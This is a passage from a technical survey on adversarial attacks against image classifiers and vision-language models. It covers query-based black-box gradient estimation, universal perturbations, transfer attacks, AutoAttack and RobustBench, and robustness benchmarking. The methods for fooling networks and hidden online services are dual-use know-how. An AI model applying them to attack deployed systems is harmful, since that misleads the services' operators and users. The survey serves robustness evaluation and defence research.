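The first version of the benchmark, by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), used six attacks and made them comparable in a different way. It summed a network's accuracy under each attack over six strengths, then divided the total by the corresponding total for networks trained against that attack. A score of 50 means that the network was half as accurate as those trained against the attack. This method adjusts for how hard an attack is to resist, whereas the human study adjusts for how visible it is.

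On that scale, stronger L∞ training eventually reduced robustness to other attacks. Raising the training limit from 4 to 32 pixel levels out of 255 increased the score against L∞ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1, but lowered the average over the six other attacks from 42.3 to 31.8. The best L2-trained network averaged 50.7. The attacks again included JPEG, which may have contributed to this lead too.

Some newer networks did well on the 2023 benchmark without training against attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large scored 19.2% on UA2, although the L∞ attack reduced its accuracy to zero. The best network, DINOv2, scored 27.7% on UA2 and appeared to keep 15.3% accuracy under the L∞ attack, but this fell to zero when Kaufmann and colleagues used the stronger APGD attack instead. The eight UA2 attacks use the same kind of simple search as the original L∞ attack, so DINOv2's UA2 score may also be too high.

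Perceptual training had a smaller lead here than in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests. On 100 ImageNet classes, it scored 26.2% on UA2. The best L2-trained network scored 25.0% in the detailed results but 22.6% in the main text.

Kaufmann and colleagues also checked whether people could still recognise the altered images. Human raters chose the right label for 95.4% of the unaltered images and 91.2% of the altered ones. Their accuracy was lower on Glitch images, at 80.2%, and they marked 16% of those images as too corrupted or ambiguous to label. A network's errors on Glitch images are therefore weaker evidence of a flaw, since people could not always name the object either.

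## Does the method work without gradients, or with one perturbation for every input?

Almost every attack described so far uses the network's gradients and computes a new perturbation for each input. However, an attacker cannot get gradients from an online image-recognition service that keeps its network private and returns only labels and perhaps scores, and an attacker disrupting live video may not have time to run an optimiser on each frame. Researchers have adapted the Carlini and Wagner objective to both situations.

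### Estimating a gradient from outputs

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, keep the squared L2 distance, the weight c and the margin loss. Their attacker sees only the probabilities F, so they replace each logit with the logarithm of a probability:

f(x′) = max( max{log F(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − log F(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The stated purpose of the logarithm is to keep one dominant class from drowning out the others, but it also lets the attacker recover the original logit margin, provided that the service reports its probabilities precisely enough. Softmax divides every class's term by the same sum, which cancels in the difference, so log Fᵢ − log Fₜ is exactly Zᵢ − Zₜ.

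To estimate how f responds to one input value, the attacker raises that value slightly, lowers it slightly, and compares the two outputs:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here eᵢ is 1 at value i and 0 elsewhere, and h is 0.0001. On the two-value classifier at (0.3, 0.5), raising the first value by h gives f = 0.9997 and lowering it gives 1.0003. Dividing the difference, −0.0006, by 0.0002 gives −3, the exact derivative. If the service rounded its probabilities to whole percentages, class B would get 27% both times and the estimate would be zero. Defensive distillation could also stop this attack, because probabilities that round to zero have no finite logarithm.

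The main problem is the number of queries. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, so at two queries per value, one full gradient takes 6,144 queries. The full Carlini and Wagner attack, with up to 90,000 gradients, would need about 553 million.

ZOO therefore updates only 128 randomly chosen values at a time, which takes 256 queries per iteration. On ImageNet, it searches for a 32×32 pattern and enlarges it to cover the image, moving to finer patterns for difficult targets. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues had to replace the tanh substitution with projection, because the two outputs for a nearly black or white pixel were too close to distinguish numerically.

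When each wrong class was targeted, ZOO succeeded on 98.9% of MNIST attacks with a mean L2 distance of 1.99, compared with 100% and 2.01 for the white-box attack. On CIFAR-10, ZOO succeeded on 96.8% with a mean distance of 0.40, compared with 100% and 0.38 for the white-box attack. Attacks made using a substitute network succeeded only 26.7% of the time on MNIST and 5.3% on CIFAR-10, but the substitute's training started from just 150 images.

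ImageNet was harder for ZOO, whose untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9% of images with up to 384,000 queries each and perturbations about three times as long as the white-box attack's. A targeted attack chosen for its difficulty, which aimed to get an image of a bagel classified as a grand piano, first succeeded after about 3.9 million queries.

### Fewer queries by splitting the problem

*On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2019) also uses ADMM. Of the two copies of the perturbation, z handles the norm and the valid pixel range, which takes no queries, and δ handles the network. Running a whole L2 attack for every update of δ, as the white-box framework does, would take far too many queries.

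Their ZO-ADMM attack replaces the loss with a straight-line approximation at the current δ, plus a penalty of weight η for moving far from it. The update then has a formula:

δ ← (ηδ + ρb − ĝ) / (η + ρ)

The vector b is z plus ADMM's running correction, and ĝ is an estimate of the gradient. Each round needs only one such estimate, and ZO-ADMM makes it cheaper by changing all n input values at once:

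ĝ = (n / νQ) Σⱼ [ f(x₀ + δ + νuⱼ) − f(x₀ + δ) ] uⱼ

Each uⱼ is a random direction of length 1, and ν is the distance moved. With Q = 20 directions, an estimate takes 21 queries for an image of any size.

Suppose the two directions drawn for the two-value classifier are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and ν is small. The loss falls by 5 per unit along the first and stays level along the second. The first contributes 2 × (−5) × (0.6, 0.8) = (−6, −8), the second contributes nothing, and their average is the exact gradient, (−3, −4). The estimate is exact here because the directions are perpendicular and there are as many of them as input values. With 20 directions for 3,072 values, a typical estimate points about 85 degrees away from the true gradient. Each step then goes only slightly downhill, and the attack relies on the errors averaging out over many rounds.

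BO-ADMM uses Bayesian optimisation for the same update. It fits a statistical model to the outputs seen so far, predicts the results of untried perturbations and how uncertain each prediction is, and queries the perturbation with the largest expected improvement.

| Attack | MNIST queries | MNIST success | MNIST L2 | CIFAR queries | CIFAR success | CIFAR L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 12,161 | 98.8% | 1.98 | 9,982 | 97.6% | 0.36 |
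| ZO-ADMM | 494 | 98.3% | 1.98 | 421 | 98.7% | 0.42 |
| BO-ADMM | 52 | 87% | 7.7 | 46 | 84.1% | 5.29 |

ZO-ADMM cut the number of queries by about 96% on both datasets. These counts include only queries up to the first success, but the attack keeps shrinking the perturbation afterwards, so the small distances probably took more queries than the table lists. BO-ADMM needs even fewer queries, but its perturbations are very large. A length of 5.29 on CIFAR-10, spread evenly, would change every colour value by 24 levels out of 255. Starting with Bayesian optimisation and finishing with ZO-ADMM worked better than either alone, reaching ZO-ADMM's distance with 380 queries on MNIST and 320 on CIFAR-10.

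For random ImageNet targets, ZO-ADMM needed 16,058 queries and ZOO needed 2.11 million. An appendix lists ten times as many queries for ZO-ADMM. This is probably a typo in the exponent, since another comparison in the same appendix lists 16,390.

When a service returns only a label, the loss is either 1 or −1, with no slope, so ZO-ADMM averages it over ten random points nearby. It also starts from an image of the target class and works back towards the original. On MNIST, it took 7,603 queries to get about as close to the original as the boundary attack, an earlier label-only method, got in 25,328.

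Without gradients, the framework can still minimise the L0, L1 and L2 norms of the perturbation, but Zhao and colleagues only limit the L∞ norm rather than minimising it. On MNIST, the L0 version changed 18.5 pixels on average, the L1 version had a mean L1 norm of 10.5, and the L2 version had a mean L2 norm of 1.93. The white-box ADMM attacks of 2018 averaged 15.7, 10.6 and 1.87 on these measures, but on other images.

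All these tests used undefended networks. They show that hiding the parameters of such a network gives little protection if an attacker can query it often enough. A white-box test can't show this, because it doesn't measure how much an attacker could learn from the outputs alone.

### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation v must satisfy two conditions, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, state in essentially this form:

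‖v‖ ≤ ε and P( C(x + v) ≠ C(x) ) ≥ r

The probability is over images x drawn from the data, and r is the desired fooling rate. A changed label counts toward this rate whether or not the original label was correct.

Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of images. For each image x, if x + v keeps the original label, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that alters the label, adds that change to v, and projects v back within the limit. It repeats the pass until v changes the labels of enough images.

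With an L∞ limit of 10 levels out of 255, perturbations computed from 10,000 ImageNet training images fooled six networks on 77.8% to 93.7% of the 50,000 validation images. For one of the networks, GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, still fooled it on more than 30% of the validation images. The perturbations also transferred between networks, and one computed for VGG-19 fooled the other five on 53.6% to 73.5% of images.

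A universal perturbation is larger than one made for a single image. The L2 limit in these experiments was 2,000 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 7.8 when pixels run from 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack on Inception v3 had averaged 0.32 with a separate perturbation for each image. The networks and image sizes differed, but not enough to explain a factor of about 25.

The two-value classifier shows why a universal attack can fool fewer inputs than a per-input attack with perturbations of the same length. Adding v = (0.12, 0.16) raises class B's score relative to A's by 1 for every input, which moves nearby class A inputs into B but pushes class B inputs further into B. If half the inputs were on each side of the boundary, all 0.2 away from it, per-input perturbations of length 0.2 could fool the classifier on all of them, but a single perturbation of that length could fool it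 on at most half.

In real networks, the directions that cross decision boundaries have more in common across images than this example might suggest. On the network CaffeNet, random perturbations of length 2,000 fooled 10% of images, while the universal perturbation fooled 85%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the directions in which individual images most easily crossed a boundary lay largely in a small subspace. A random perturbation from just 100 of its dimensions fooled nearly 38% of new images. On GoogLeNet, the universal perturbation also sent most images to a few dominant labels, much as v sends inputs to class B.

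### Training a generator with the margin loss

Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, use the Carlini and Wagner loss to train a universal adversarial network, a generator that turns 100 random numbers into a perturbation δ without seeing the image. Training scales δ to an allowed size, adds it to many different images, clips the results and runs them through the target network. The gradients pass back through the target network but update only the generator.

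The scaling is δ′ = ωδ, where ω is at most ε/‖δ‖ₚ and p is 2 or ∞. Training begins with δ′ at about a tenth of the limit and increases ω whenever the loss stops improving. For an image that the target network assigns to class y, the untargeted loss is:

max( log F(x + δ′)_y − max{log F(x + δ′)ᵢ : i ≠ y} , −κ ) + α‖δ′‖ₚ

The first term is ZOO's margin with the roles of the classes reversed, and the second penalises the perturbation's size. Hayes and Danezis set κ = 0 and α = 4. If training rescales every output to exactly the current length, the second term is constant and has no effect, so it may be mainly the scaling that keeps the perturbation small.

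The next table gives error rates on validation images, in percent, with the figures for Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm in brackets.

| Dataset and network | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 69.5 (67.0) | 66.6 (57.2) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 84.2 (84.9) | 85.1 (76.0) |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 75.9 (76.7) | 75.0 (67.9) |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 86.0 (88.6) | 84.6 (82.3) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 91.4 (90.1) | 88.1 (87.9) |
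| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 76.5 (77.1) | 77.1 (73.8) |

Hayes and Danezis's claim to "consistently outperform" the earlier method holds under L∞, but under L2 their generator did worse on four of the six networks. The ImageNet networks misclassify 22% to 29% of unaltered images, so the error rates overstate the attack's effect if they include those images.

The generator can also target a specific class. A single pattern made Inception v3 label 65.4% of ImageNet images as golf balls, and the texture of a golf ball was visible in the pattern.

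Hayes and Danezis then alternated between training a generator and retraining a CIFAR-10 network on its output, for 20 rounds. After each retraining, the network classified nearly all the known adversarial images correctly, but a new generator could still find perturbations that fooled it on many images. Attack success was 25% lower in the last round than in the first, and had levelled off by then.

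### Borrowing gradients from other networks

A black-box attacker can also avoid estimating gradients by attacking substitute models, as Carlini and Wagner did in their high-confidence transfer test. Newer attacks combine several substitutes and use a few queries to the real target to adjust how much each one counts. *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) tested whether those queries help.

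The benchmark covers 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and compares eight such attacks with simpler baselines. The attacks succeeded often when the substitutes belonged to the same family of designs as the target, and far less often when they didn't. Adjusting the weights never beat a baseline that simply averaged the substitutes and used queries only to check whether the attack had worked. *TransferBench* concludes that earlier evaluations were biased towards easy cases, and that robust targets remain an open problem for these attacks.

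*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) also found that similarity matters, in this case between how the substitutes and the target were trained. With ordinary substitutes, an ensemble attack called BASES fooled a highly robust network, Swin-L, on only 1.26% of images. Adding robust substitutes raised this to 12.55%. Against an undefended network, robust substitutes lowered the attack's success from 81% to 18%. A transfer attack may therefore fail only because the attacker chose the wrong substitutes.

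### Different tests, different results

Djilani and colleagues also ran several attacks on the same robust ImageNet networks, with an L∞ limit of 4/255. The table gives success rates in percent. AutoAttack is a standard suite of strong attacks, and Square Attack uses only the target's scores.

| Attack | Robust ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 43.84 | 25.98 |
| Square Attack | 16.05 | 8.65 |
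| Universal perturbation | 1.02 | 0.21 |

The universal perturbation in the last row came from a different, undefended network, so the test measured transfer as well as universality. At this small limit, such a perturbation fooled even an undefended ResNet-50 only about 7% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that these networks have almost no weaknesses shared across images. A fair test of that would compute the perturbation on the robust network itself.

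The ranking of networks can change too. One defence that combined a robust network with an ordinary one came second among the nine tested against AutoAttack, but it did worse than networks with plain adversarial training against seven attacks that used substitutes. Djilani and colleagues suspect this is because the ordinary network resembles the substitutes that attackers normally use.

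## How is a suite of attacks put together and run on a trained network?

Different attacks catch different errors, so an evaluator who wants to measure a network's robustness runs several attacks and combines the results. The procedure has five steps:

1. State the threat model: what counts as an error, what the attacker knows about the network, and which changes the attacker may make. For example, the attacker may want any wrong class, know all the parameters, and be able to change each pixel value by at most 8/255.
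2. Choose the attacks and a limit on the queries they may use per image.
3. Run all the attacks on the same images and record the smallest successful perturbation that each attack finds.
4. For each image, keep the smallest of these perturbations. An image that the network gets wrong unaltered counts as zero.
5. For each ε, plot the share of images whose smallest perturbation is larger than ε.

The query limit has to cover everything an attack does. Cinà and colleagues point out that some attacks restart themselves or search for good settings internally, which gives them an advantage over attacks that make one plain run.

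Testing on more images gives a more precise estimate of robust accuracy. When robust accuracy is near 50%, the margin of error is about three percentage points with 1,000 images and about one with 10,000. Two attacks run on the same network and images are easier to compare, because a difference of 0.1 points on 1,000 images means that one attack fooled the network on exactly one more image.

A suite of fixed-budget attacks needs a separate run for each ε. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) measures robustness by running one such suite at several L∞ limits on 1,024 images per network. It also repeats the standard advice to adapt some attacks to the defence, use attacks that differ from one another, and check that they have converged.

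### AutoAttack

The suite in that study was AutoAttack, the most common one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed it because many defences had looked strong only until someone tested them with a better-tuned attack. AutoAttack needs no tuning. Its four members always run with the same settings:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** makes one run of 100 steps towards any wrong class.
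- **APGD with a logit ratio** makes nine runs of 100 steps, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- **FAB** is a minimum-norm attack that treats the boundary between two classes as flat, much as DeepFool does. It also makes nine targeted runs of 100 steps.
- **Square Attack** sees only the network's scores. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

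APGD sets its step size automatically. The first step has size 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted region. In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it goes back to the best point so far.

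The logit ratio is a relative of Carlini and Wagner's margin loss. For an image of class y, the untargeted version lowers

(Z_y − max{Zᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the usual margin, which is negative when the network is wrong. Dividing by the second difference removes the scale of the logits. With logits of 10, 6 and 2, the margin is 4 and the ratio is 4/8 = 0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100, roughly what defensive distillation does, raises the margin to 400 and leaves the ratio at 0.5. The targeted version in AutoAttack has a slightly different denominator.

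The scale of the logits matters most for cross-entropy, whose gradient can round to zero when they are large. On one CIFAR-10 network with large logits, APGD left 79.7% accuracy with cross-entropy and 41.2% with the targeted ratio loss. The plain margin loss does nearly as well as the ratio loss in most cases. Across 43 networks, APGD left an average accuracy of 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin and 48.5% with the ratio. On individual networks, the margin was up to 21 points worse than the ratio and never more than 5 points better.

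Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published papers. It reduced accuracy below the reported figure for all but one network. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack left accuracy 0.03 points above the published figure, which came from an attack with 180 restarts.

The next table shows the accuracy, in percent, of five of the CIFAR-10 networks under each attack at an L∞ limit of about 8/255.

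| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, ratio | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 66.6 | 59.5 | 62.5 |
| B | 59.1 | 33.6 | 31.2 | 64.2 | 29.4 | 58.6 |
| C | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| D | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| E | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

On network A, one good attack would have been enough. On C, D and E, at least one attack failed badly while another worked. Combining attacks also helped on B, where FAB alone left 31.2% but all four attacks together left 29.4%, because the others fooled the network on some images that FAB had missed. The four results for B average 47%, which would be a poor summary because a real attacker can use whichever attack works. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) recall in *RobustBench* that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, was criticized for averaging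 in this way.

### One leaderboard, one radius

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, and *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as the field's most widely used standard benchmark. It ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at a fixed ε for each norm and dataset. The ε is 8/255 for L∞ on the CIFAR datasets, 4/255 for L∞ on ImageNet, and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, and each one gets only the images on which the earlier attacks failed.

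Croce and colleagues exclude networks whose gradients are mostly zero, networks that behave randomly, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because standard attacks tend to fail on these networks whether or not the networks are robust. AutoAttack also issues a warning when Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the three gradient-based attacks have finished. Square Attack does not use gradients and should rarely succeed where gradient-based attacks fail, so such a drop suggests that the gradients were misleading.

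Network E in the table triggered this warning. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack on it from 30 starting points instead of one, and its accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. The leaderboard therefore has a separate column for the lowest accuracy anyone has found, and the RobustBench website describes AutoAttack and attacks designed for a particular defence as complementary. The two columns have been very close for the strongest networks. The leading CIFAR-10 network in the later revision of the 2020 paper had 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the best known attack.

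### Three objections

Scionis and colleagues argue that this way of measuring robustness has three faults. Testing at a single ε cannot rank networks whose robustness curves cross. AutoAttack doesn't show how much lower a better set of attacks could push the accuracy. Its query budget also can't be adjusted, so an evaluator can't use fewer queries to get a rough answer or more to get a better one.

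The curves of two networks' accuracy against attack radius can cross. At the usual L2 radius of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network labelled C19 kept 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and another, C9, kept 58.9%, but C9 was more robust at larger radii. When Scionis and colleagues reran AutoAttack at ten radii under L2, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking.

Under L∞ the problem is milder. All ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places in the ranking, but only one pair changed order beyond the usual radius. Most of the movement must have happened at smaller radii, where accuracy on unaltered images has more influence on the ranking.

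The user can't set how many queries AutoAttack makes per image, and the number varies widely between networks. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, the average ranged from about 190 on networks that lost all their accuracy to 7,566 on the most robust one. Judging from their figures, an image takes nearly 10,000 queries if it survives all four attacks and about 200 if it doesn't, so AutoAttack uses most of its queries on images for which it finds no adversarial example.

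### Giving queries to the attacks that help most

Scionis and colleagues instead propose using only minimum-norm attacks, so one run per image gives the whole robustness curve. They start with a pool of seven attacks. They can run each attack in its ordinary form, towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes and, for most attacks, from five random starting points. Each run may use up to 1,000 queries. Running everything would take a lot of computation, so they search for a selection that needs less but still comes close to the whole pool's attack frontier, as measured by AttackBench's optimality score.

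The search begins with no queries for any run. It then considers every way of giving one run more queries, in multiples of 100, and calculates the gain per added query:

gain = (optimality after − optimality before) / (queries added)

The procedure makes the change with the highest gain and repeats until it reaches the total limit or no change improves the score. Optimality in this formula is an average over a set of networks.

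Suppose attack A reaches 90% optimality with 200 queries, and attack B reaches 40% with 100. A gains 45 points per 100 queries and B gains 40, so the search chooses A first. Another 200 queries for A would then raise optimality to 92%, while 100 queries for B would raise it to 93%. B now gains three points per 100 queries and A only one, so the search adds B, which is much weaker on its own but finds errors that A misses.

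This is a greedy search, so it may miss a better combination. It gives queries to a run from a random starting point only if the ordinary run of the same attack has some, and it never gives a run towards a less likely class more queries than the run towards the next more likely one.

One of the seven attacks, APGDmin, is new. It combines APGD's step-size rule with FMN's radius, which shrinks after a success and grows after a failure.

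Scionis and colleagues saved the selection at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Each larger ensemble extends the previous one, so an evaluator can stop early and continue later. The table below shows how the largest ensemble divides its 12,000 queries among the attacks, combining all runs of each attack. A dash means that the attack does not support the norm.

| Attack | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
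| σ-zero | 8,500 | – | – | – |
| APGDmin | – | 9,000 | 2,900 | 7,500 |
| PDPGD | 3,200 | 2,700 | 0 | 3,500 |
| PDGD | – | – | 6,100 | – |
| ALMA | – | 0 | 3,000 | – |
| FMN | 300 | 300 | 0 | 1,000 |

Most of these queries go to repeated runs of a few attacks. Under L1, for example, APGDmin uses 7,000 of its 9,000 queries for runs from random starting points. Much of the variety in these ensembles therefore comes from different starting points and target classes.

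### Results on 30 networks

Scionis and colleagues used 20 robust CIFAR-10 networks and 10 robust ImageNet networks, with 1,000 images for each. They chose the ensembles of attacks using 17 networks and held out the other 13 for testing. Average optimality differed by less than 0.4 points between the two groups, so the choice of attacks carried over well. However, most of the held-out networks share both a dataset and at least one author with one of the 17, so they were not entirely new.

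Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten radii for each network and joined the points with straight lines to get a curve. They also compared accuracy at the usual radius alone. The table gives the number of held-out networks, out of 13, on which the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack.

| Comparison | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality, 4,000 queries | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| Optimality, 12,000 queries | 13 | 12 | 10 |
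| Accuracy at the usual radius, 12,000 queries | 10 | 13 | 5 |

The L2 result is the most convincing. At the usual radius, the largest ensemble lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. On one ImageNet network, accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble.

Under L∞, AutoAttack did better at the usual radius of 8/255 on eight of the 13 networks. The difference was one or two images out of 1,000 on five of those eight, and nine at most. AutoAttack is therefore at least as good for someone who needs only the accuracy at this radius, where it also used fewer queries than the largest ensemble on every network.

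The straight lines between measured points may explain part of the ensembles' lead in L∞ optimality. Where the true curve lies below the straight line, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. For example, if a curve fell as (1 − ε)² and were measured without error at accuracies of 100%, 90%, 80% and so on down to zero, the straight lines alone would reduce its optimality by about 0.9 points. The ensembles' average lead was only about 0.3 points under L∞. Their lead of about 2.4 points under L2 is harder to explain this way.

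Additional queries helped most under L1, where the ensembles' average optimality rose from 97.8% at 4,000 queries to 98.9% at 12,000. Under L∞ it rose only from 99.3% to 99.6%. For L0, which AutoAttack does not cover, the largest ensemble scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on the held-out networks.

These scores only partly address the second objection, because they compare an ensemble with its own pool rather than with the true worst case. The pool also contains only gradient-based attacks, so Scionis and colleagues warn against relying on it for defences that make gradients misleading. AutoAttack, by contrast, includes Square Attack, which does not use gradients.

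### Ranking defences without choosing a radius

To rank networks, Scionis and colleagues reverse the idea of the attack frontier. For each image, they take the largest distance that any network in the group achieves under the ensemble. These distances form the defence frontier, the curve of an imaginary network that is as robust on every image as the best real one. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) of a network is

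DOI = (area under the network's curve) / (area under the defence frontier)

As in the optimality score, each area is a mean distance. Suppose network P fails at distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 on four images, and network Q fails at 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 on the same four images. The defence frontier is 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.275. P's mean is 0.225, so its DOI is 82%. Q's mean is 0.2, so its DOI is 73%.

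The index removes the need to choose one radius, but it weights all radii equally, including those far beyond the usual limits. If P's last distance were 0.8 instead of 0.4, Q's DOI would fall from 73% to 53% even though Q had not changed. Scionis and colleagues fix the group of networks so that scores remain comparable. They also advise users to look at the part of the curve that matters for their purpose, since users can't tell from the area whether a network is strong at small or large perturbations.

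The rankings hardly depended on the query limit. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the ranking was the same at all three limits.

### Does robustness under L2 carry over?

The original 2017 paper advised defenders to ensure robustness under L2, arguing that a defence that stops the L2 attack will also stop the L0 and L∞ attacks. The DOI rankings can be used to test this advice. The table shows where five of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks rank.

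| Network | Trained against | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | L∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | **1** |
| C11 | L2 | 5 | 2 | **1** | 12 |
| C8 | L1 | 3 | **1** | 3 | 16 |
| C16 | L0 | **1** | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| C9 | L1, L2 and L∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

C11 is the most robust network under L2 but only 12th under L∞. At the usual L∞ radius it keeps 44.0% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for C6. The five best networks under L2 all rank in the lower half under L∞. L2 rankings are a better guide to L1 rankings, since the same five networks are among the top six under L1. C9 was trained against three norms together but is not strong under all of them.

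The advice fails for networks like these because a guarantee in one norm can imply little or nothing in another. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each of them by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74. A network that resists every perturbation up to an L2 length of 0.5 is therefore guaranteed to resist L∞ changes only up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. It has no guarantee for L0, because changing a single value from 0 to 1 already gives an L2 length of 1.

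The advice made more sense for defences such as distillation, which stopped attacks by spoiling the gradients without moving the adversarial examples much farther away. If the L2 attack can get past the spoiled gradients, the other two attacks probably can too. That reasoning does not justify skipping the other norms when a network has real but limited robustness.

The rankings agree much better on ImageNet, where the same three networks are in the top four under every norm. However, all ten ImageNet networks were trained against L∞ attacks, so none specializes in another norm.

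### Rejecting a network early

An evaluator who already has a full result for one network can sometimes reject a new one with fewer queries. Suppose C6 is the network in use, C9 is a possible replacement, and L∞ attacks are the concern. The evaluator has tested C6 with the full 12,000 queries per image and first tests C9 with only 4,000.

C9's curve is below C6's at every radius. At 8/255, C9 has 36.0% accuracy and C6 has 66.7%. More queries could lower C9's curve by finding smaller perturbations, but could not raise it, so the evaluator can stop here and save 8,000 queries per image, or eight million for 1,000 images. If the curves had been close or had crossed, the evaluator could have continued the same run to 8,000 or 12,000 queries.

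Scionis and colleagues conclude that C9 is less robust than C6 at every perturbation size. That is very likely, but the curves alone don't prove it, because C6's curve is also only an upper bound. A new attack that works especially well on C6 could reverse the order. Ruling this out at 8/255 would require proving that C6 resists every permitted change on more than 36.0% of the images.

### Testing models that answer questions about images

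The same procedure can be used on a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written question and produces a written answer. The evaluator first has to decide when an answer counts as wrong. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) tested two open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and the smaller Llama 3.2 Vision, on 500 questions about photographs from the VQA v2 dataset.

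The attacker knew all the model's parameters and could change the image but not the question. The only attack was projected gradient descent under L∞, with 5 steps at the smallest perturbation limit and 30 at the largest. The model's answer counted as correct if it matched one of several human answers, contained one, or was contained in one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No attack | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 128/255 | 255/255 |
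|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 87.4 | 80.4 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 67.4 | 51.4 |
| Llama | 42.8 | 36.2 | 33.0 | 36.2 | 37.4 | 31.4 |

Both models lost accuracy even at 2/255, a change people can hardly see. Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was more robust, because its accuracy never fell by more than 10.4 points, while LLaVA's fell by 36.

The numbers do not support this conclusion well. Llama started at 42.8% accuracy, far below the 75.2% its developer, Meta, reported on the full dataset. Fox and colleagues suspect a problem in their own set-up, such as the format of the prompts. Llama therefore had fewer correct answers to lose. At a limit of 2/255, Llama lost 15% of its correct answers and LLaVA lost 8%. LLaVA lost the larger share only at the two largest limits, where the changes are easy to see.

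The attack was also too weak to measure robustness. An attacker with a larger perturbation limit ε can reuse the images that worked at a smaller one, so true robust accuracy never rises with ε. Llama's measured accuracy rose from 33.0% at 8/255 to 37.4% at 128/255. If both runs used the same questions, the search at 128/255 missed errors that the search at 8/255 had found. Keeping the smallest perturbation that worked for each image would have prevented this.

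In the last column, at 255/255, the attacker may replace the photograph with any image, yet LLaVA still gave the right answer 51.4% of the time. Some questions are easy to guess from their wording, but a good attack could presumably find an image that suggests a wrong answer to most of them. One possible cause of the high accuracy is the loss. The published update rule depends on the image and the question but not on a correct answer, so the attack may not have directly optimized against that answer.

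Fox and colleagues describe earlier attacks on OpenFlamingo, another open vision-language model, in which changes of only 1/255 gave complete control of its captions. Their own figures for LLaVA and Llama are therefore best read as loose upper bounds. They list AutoAttack and Carlini and Wagner's attack among the tests still to be done.

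## Why can a network survive a whole suite and still not be robust?

Suppose every attack in a suite fails to fool a network on some image within the limit ε. An evaluator who concludes that the network is robust on that image is relying on this argument:

1. The attacks found no error within ε of the image.
2. If there were an error within ε, at least one of the attacks would have found it.
3. Therefore, there is no error within ε.

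The first premise is only a record of what happened, and it is usually true, though a programming fault can make it false. According to *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), the projected-gradient attacks in four widely used libraries returned the last image they tried, even if that image didn't fool the network and an earlier one had.

The second premise is much weaker, because the main evidence for it is that the attacks have worked on other networks, and a new defence may remove something the attacks relied on.

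Suppose that 900 of 1,000 images have an error within ε, so the true robust accuracy is 10%. If the suite normally finds 95% of these errors, it misses 45, so 145 images survive and the measured robust accuracy is 14.5%. Now suppose a defence leaves every error where it was but makes the suite find only 20% of them. The suite misses 720, and the measured robust accuracy rises to 82% even though the true value is still 10%.

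### Gradients that lead nowhere

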